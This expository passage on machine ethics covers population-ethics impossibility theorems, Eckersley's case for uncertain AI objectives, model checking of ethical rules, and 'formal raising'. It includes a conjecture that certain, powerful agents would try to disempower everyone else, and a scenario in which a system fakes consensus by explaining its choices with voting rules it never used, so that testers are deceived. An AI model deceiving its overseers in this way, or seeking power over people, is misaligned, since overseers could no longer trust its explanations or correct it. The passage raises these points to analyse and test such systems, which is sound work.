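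The table gives a version of his proof with invented numbers. His conditions require only that each comparison hold for some large enough number of people. In every row, one of the conditions requires the left population to be at least as good as the right one, and in the third row, strictly better.

| Population | Compared with | Reason for the ranking | Theory that rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
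| 20 people at 100, one at −1 | 10 at 100, 11 at 3 | A small gain for one person can't make up for huge losses to ten | Maximin |
| 10 at 100, 11 at 3 | 2,020 at 3 | Adding ten excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living | Total utilitarianism |
| 2,020 at 3 | 2,020 at 2 | Everyone is better off | Complete indifference |
| 2,020 at 2 | 20 at 100, 2,000 at 1 | Gains for enough of the worst off can outweigh losses to a few, if everyone ends up equal | Maximax |
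| 20 at 100, 2,000 at 1 | 20 at 100, one at −1 | Adding lives worth living is at least as good as adding lives not worth living | Critical-level utilitarianism |

The last row ends with the population that begins the first row. Anyone who accepts all five comparisons and transitivity has to conclude that this population is better than itself.

Maximin ranks populations by their worst-off member, and maximax by their best-off member. Complete indifference treats all populations as equally good. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, here 10, from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life at 1 counts as −9. The 2,000 extra lives in the last row count as −18,000, while the one life at −1 counts as −11. Each theory fails exactly one of the five tests in the table, so a designer who used the five conditions as filters would reject all five theories.

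*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves a similar theorem for people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It assumes that they reject a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Adding up welfare implies that ten people at −100 together with 2,001 people at 1 are better than ten people at 100, by a total of 1,001 to 1,000. Someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but deny that any number of dull lives could make up for the ten people's agony.

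Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows that the theorems can be proved without transitivity, so dropping it does not avoid them. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, argues that the theorems fall short of their goal, partly because some use a condition that is only supposedly egalitarian. Thomas has also challenged the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. If the series had a gap, perhaps no number of lives below it could equal the value of one life above it. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that lotteries fill any such gap, because small enough changes in the odds can make the difference in value as small as needed.

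A correct model may exist even if every candidate tested fails. Moberger, in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that impossibility results support neither scepticism about morality nor the view that there are no moral facts. The results show that at least one of the conditions is false or that some judgement behind them needs revising, as reflective equilibrium would lead us to expect.

### Eckersley's use of the theorems

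An assistant that books Ana's appointments will never have to choose between populations, but Eckersley thinks that other systems already face similar choices. A system that divides doctors' time, laboratory tests and money between patients also trades off how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have. Britain's National Health Service assigns a fixed value to each year of life, adjusted for its quality, and an AI system that adopted this measure would inherit its paradoxes. Eckersley expects the same problem wherever a system pursues several goals that can't be reduced to one another, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Research on fair decisions has already produced its own impossibility results.

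Value learning doesn't solve this problem if the learner ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes. The people supervising it hold the conflicting principles themselves, so their choices between pairs can form a loop like the one in the table. Eckersley therefore argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should have objectives that contain explicit uncertainty, rather than a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. He represents this uncertainty in two ways.

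The simpler way is a partial ordering, which Eckersley proves must leave at least two comparisons in a loop unranked. Suppose a system is unsure only about the last row of the table. The first four rows still imply that twenty people at 100 and one at −1 are better than twenty at 100 and 2,000 at 1. They therefore rank the pair the system was supposed to be unsure about, and that ranking violates the condition.

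The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. Every complete ranking rejects at least one comparison in the loop, so the probabilities of rejecting each comparison must add up to at least 1. In a loop of *n* comparisons, it follows that

largest probability of violating a condition ≥ 1/*n*

With five comparisons, the system can't keep every probability below 20%. A system that gives each theory in the table a 20% probability reaches this limit exactly, because each theory rejects only one comparison.

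Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower everyone else, and that uncertain agents will not, unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems doubtful because an agent that can't tell which of five goals is right may still see that money and computing power would help with all five.

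### Ways out of a conflict

The most direct response to a conflict between criteria is to drop one. The remaining criteria may be consistent, and the designer then gets a model with an answer for every case. Dean Spears, commenting on *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (Thornley, 2021), urged people to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He wrote that a satisfactory population ethics is possible without that requirement, and Thornley agreed that a theory that implies the conclusion can still be satisfactory. But someone has to decide which criterion to give up, and the people who cared about it will live with the result. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system now, while philosophers are so uncertain and there is no political agreement.

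Weighing the criteria avoids abandoning any of them completely. A model with one minor fault can then beat a model with one terrible fault, whereas a filter would reject both. But the weights need a justification. Suppose a designer wants both total and average welfare to matter, and the world has ten billion people at welfare 50. Multiplying the average by ten billion makes the two count equally, with 500 billion points each. A trillion people at welfare 1 would then score 1,000 billion for the total and 10 billion for the average, which beats the present world by 1,010 billion to 1,000 billion. Eckersley likewise argues that weights that seem sensible for today's population stop protecting average welfare once technology allows a much larger population.

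The deeper objection is that weights are value judgements. Someone who gives acceptability twice the weight of coherence is judging how much agreement matters compared with being right, which is the sort of question a model of values is meant to help answer. Using further criteria to choose the weights only postpones the problem, since those criteria need weights too. A designer can reduce the problem by trying a range of weights. If one model scores highest across the range, people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the model. If the highest-scoring model changes, the designer at least learns which disagreement about weights affects the choice.

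A designer could also keep several models and treat the choice between them as a case of moral uncertainty, which means being unsure what is right even when the facts are clear. This is attractive because the models may agree about what to do. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that, given the facts about the climate, every theory of population ethics favours the same policy, so that nobody would need to solve the paradoxes before acting.

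When the models disagree, the system needs a way to combine them, and their numbers may not be comparable. Suppose it gives maximin a probability of 90% and total utilitarianism 10%. One option leaves 1,000 people at 50. The other leaves 1,000 people at 60 and one more at −10. Averaging the two theories' scores, as Dewey's learner would, gives

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,045

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 59,990 = 5,990

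The second option wins because total utilitarianism uses bigger numbers, even though the system is 90% sure of maximin, which rejects that option. Multiplying all of maximin's scores by 1,000 reverses the result without changing how maximin ranks anything. Some philosophers imagine a parliament in which delegates representing each theory vote, but Eckersley thinks this approach still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem and doesn't escape the impossibility results.

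The remaining option is for the model to give no answer in some cases. The advantage is that the system doesn't present an answer as known when nobody knows it. Parfit took this approach late in his life. Arrhenius explains in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Parfit came to think a much larger population with slightly lower welfare is only "imprecisely equally good", because quality and quantity of life conflict. This relation isn't transitive, so a long series of such steps doesn't show that the last population is as good as the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz, whose sets of utility functions can leave Ana's careers unranked, add that each population might be almost better than the one before, which would explain why people mistake it for better.

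Arrhenius and Stefánsson think the drawbacks of this treatment of the Repugnant Conclusion are too great. In their version of the argument, the original people also gain. For example, the first ten rise from 100 to 101 while ten more people are added at 20. Calling the two populations incomparable is much harder when everyone in the original population is better off. To do so, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to give the new inequality enough weight to offset gains to everyone. With that much weight on inequality, one population might not be worse than another of the same size in which everybody is better off. That would violate the Pareto principle, which most people would be very reluctant to give up.

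Arrhenius and Stefánsson also ask what someone should choose when one option is almost better than another. If the person should choose the almost better option, a series of such choices leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, even though no step was strictly an improvement.

Arrhenius and Eckersley seem to disagree about how to judge a model that leaves some pairs of populations unranked. Arrhenius's theorems don't assume that every two populations can be ranked, but his conditions require certain populations to be at least as good as others, so a model that leaves those pairs unranked still fails. Eckersley counts leaving them unranked as "uncertain satisfaction", a milder failure than ranking them the wrong way round. That is reasonable for machines that can stop and ask somebody, but some machines can't do this.

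A system still has to do something when its model doesn't rank the options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal and doing research to break the tie, but calls none of these ideal. A system that uses probabilities can follow more flexible rules. For example, it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act on odds of 65 to 35 and ask about odds of 55 to 45. Setting the margin is another value judgement, but a fairly modest one that people could adjust after seeing how often the system asks.

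### Checking the reasoning and checking the rules

Once designers have chosen a model, they have to test the system that uses it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish two kinds of property to test. The first is that the system implements its ethical reasoning correctly, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory. The second is that the designers identified the correct ethical rules. Testers check this second property with specific scenarios.

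Dennis and Fisher reject the common view that much of this is unnecessary if the people affected have stated their values and approved a readable model of them. They cite a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. The house controlled its lights and could tell people to leave. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which an action with both good and bad effects is acceptable only if the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad effect, and the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

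The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Then they simulated a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. The benefit was ten times the harm, but the lights were both a bad effect and the means to safety, so the principle ruled them out and the house did not evacuate anyone.

A homeowner who checked this model part by part would probably have found nothing wrong with the claims that safety matters far more than electricity, that wasting electricity is slightly bad, and that people shouldn't use bad means to good ends. The fault appears only when someone works out what the parts imply together. The researchers who built the house could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of having the lights on. That would make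 it a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it, so the house could go ahead with the evacuation. The verdict would change even though the fire, the lights and everyone's values stayed the same.

Dennis and Fisher use model checking to verify an implementation. A program explores every possible run of a system, or of a model of it, and looks for one that breaks a stated property. In one project, a robot had to intercept people who were walking towards danger. It ranked its possible moves by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. The researchers gave the robot two or three moves and tried every possible result of comparing them under the laws, which is 27 combinations for three moves and one law. They verified that whenever the robot chose a move that violated the third law, every other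 move violated the first or second. This shows that the robot followed Asimov's laws, but not whether it should follow them.

A test of the rules themselves used an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its principles were, from most to least serious, not to harm people, animals, itself or property. The possible landing sites were a field with power lines, a field full of people, an empty road and an empty field. The model checker went through all 15 combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if it couldn't reach the empty field. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines would violate only the principle about property, so the principles don't determine which of the two the aircraft should choose.

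Scenario tests require knowing the right answer in advance, so they work for empty-field scenarios but not for trolley problems. A set of them can also be impossible to pass. If a tester turned the five comparisons in the population table into test cases, every model with a consistent ranking would fail at least one. That failure wouldn't show a flaw in the model, because the test cases are inconsistent with each other.

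Abramowitz and Mattei describe another limit of tests based only on cases and outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. One person may demand that a particular decision be Pareto-optimal, and another that the rule behind it always produce such decisions. A Pareto-optimal outcome meets the first demand but doesn't show whether the rule meets the second.

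A clever system could exploit this gap. Suppose three residents each insist on a different two of the three conditions in a version of Arrow's theorem about voting. For any set of ballots, the system could find a result that it can explain to each resident with a voting rule that meets that resident's two conditions, even though it used none of these rules. All three residents would be satisfied, and the system would appear to have found an overlapping consensus. The deception might become apparent only when a later set of ballots required different explanations. Testers should therefore ask which rule the system used and apply that rule to many cases.

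### Formal raising

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) proposed making such checks part of an AI system's training. They build on "model raising", the idea that a language model should learn values from the start of its training, not only after it has acquired its abilities. In their version, designers write some of the values as properties that a computer can check. Each property has a declared priority, and designers can mark it as a hard constraint.

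A small program then compares possible actions. It rejects any action that breaks a hard constraint if another action breaks none. It compares the remaining actions one priority level at a time, starting from the top, and selects whichever violates fewer properties at the first level where they differ. For example, if an attacker asks where somebody is hiding, telling the truth endangers a life, which has priority 100, and lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program selects the lie without a special exception for attackers, and still records it as a violation. If two actions have identical violations, the program reports a tie instead of picking one arbitrarily.

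Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that ranking plans by ethical principles isn't new. Their addition is to use the results throughout development. Undecided cases could go to a human teacher and become new training examples, and violations could become feedback. They also outline properties of action sequences, such as never taking a dangerous action before a person has authorised it. So far their demonstration covers only the program that compares actions, and they consider it unrealistic to verify all of a large language model's internals with current techniques.

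Drechsler and Plump state that any proof is relative to the chosen properties and to how the system represents the world. The program receives labels such as "endangers human life" or "violates autonomy" and can't check whether they are accurate. If another part of the system labels emotional pressure as ordinary advice, the program can approve manipulation even if its reasoning is correct. Two institutions with different priorities can also get opposite verdicts from the same program, each with a valid proof.

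A valid proof about the program's behavior doesn't guarantee that its choices are ethical. The program records only whether an action endangers human life, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand. Suppose one option is to tell the truth and endanger a thousand people, and the other is to lie and endanger one. If the options are otherwise alike, they tie at priority 100, and the program chooses the truth because truthfulness has priority 50. A model checker could prove that this choice follows from the declared priorities. Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds and quantitative measures of risk as possible extensions, and either might fix this case. A scenario test would catch the problem, but only if someone thought to include dangers of different sizes.
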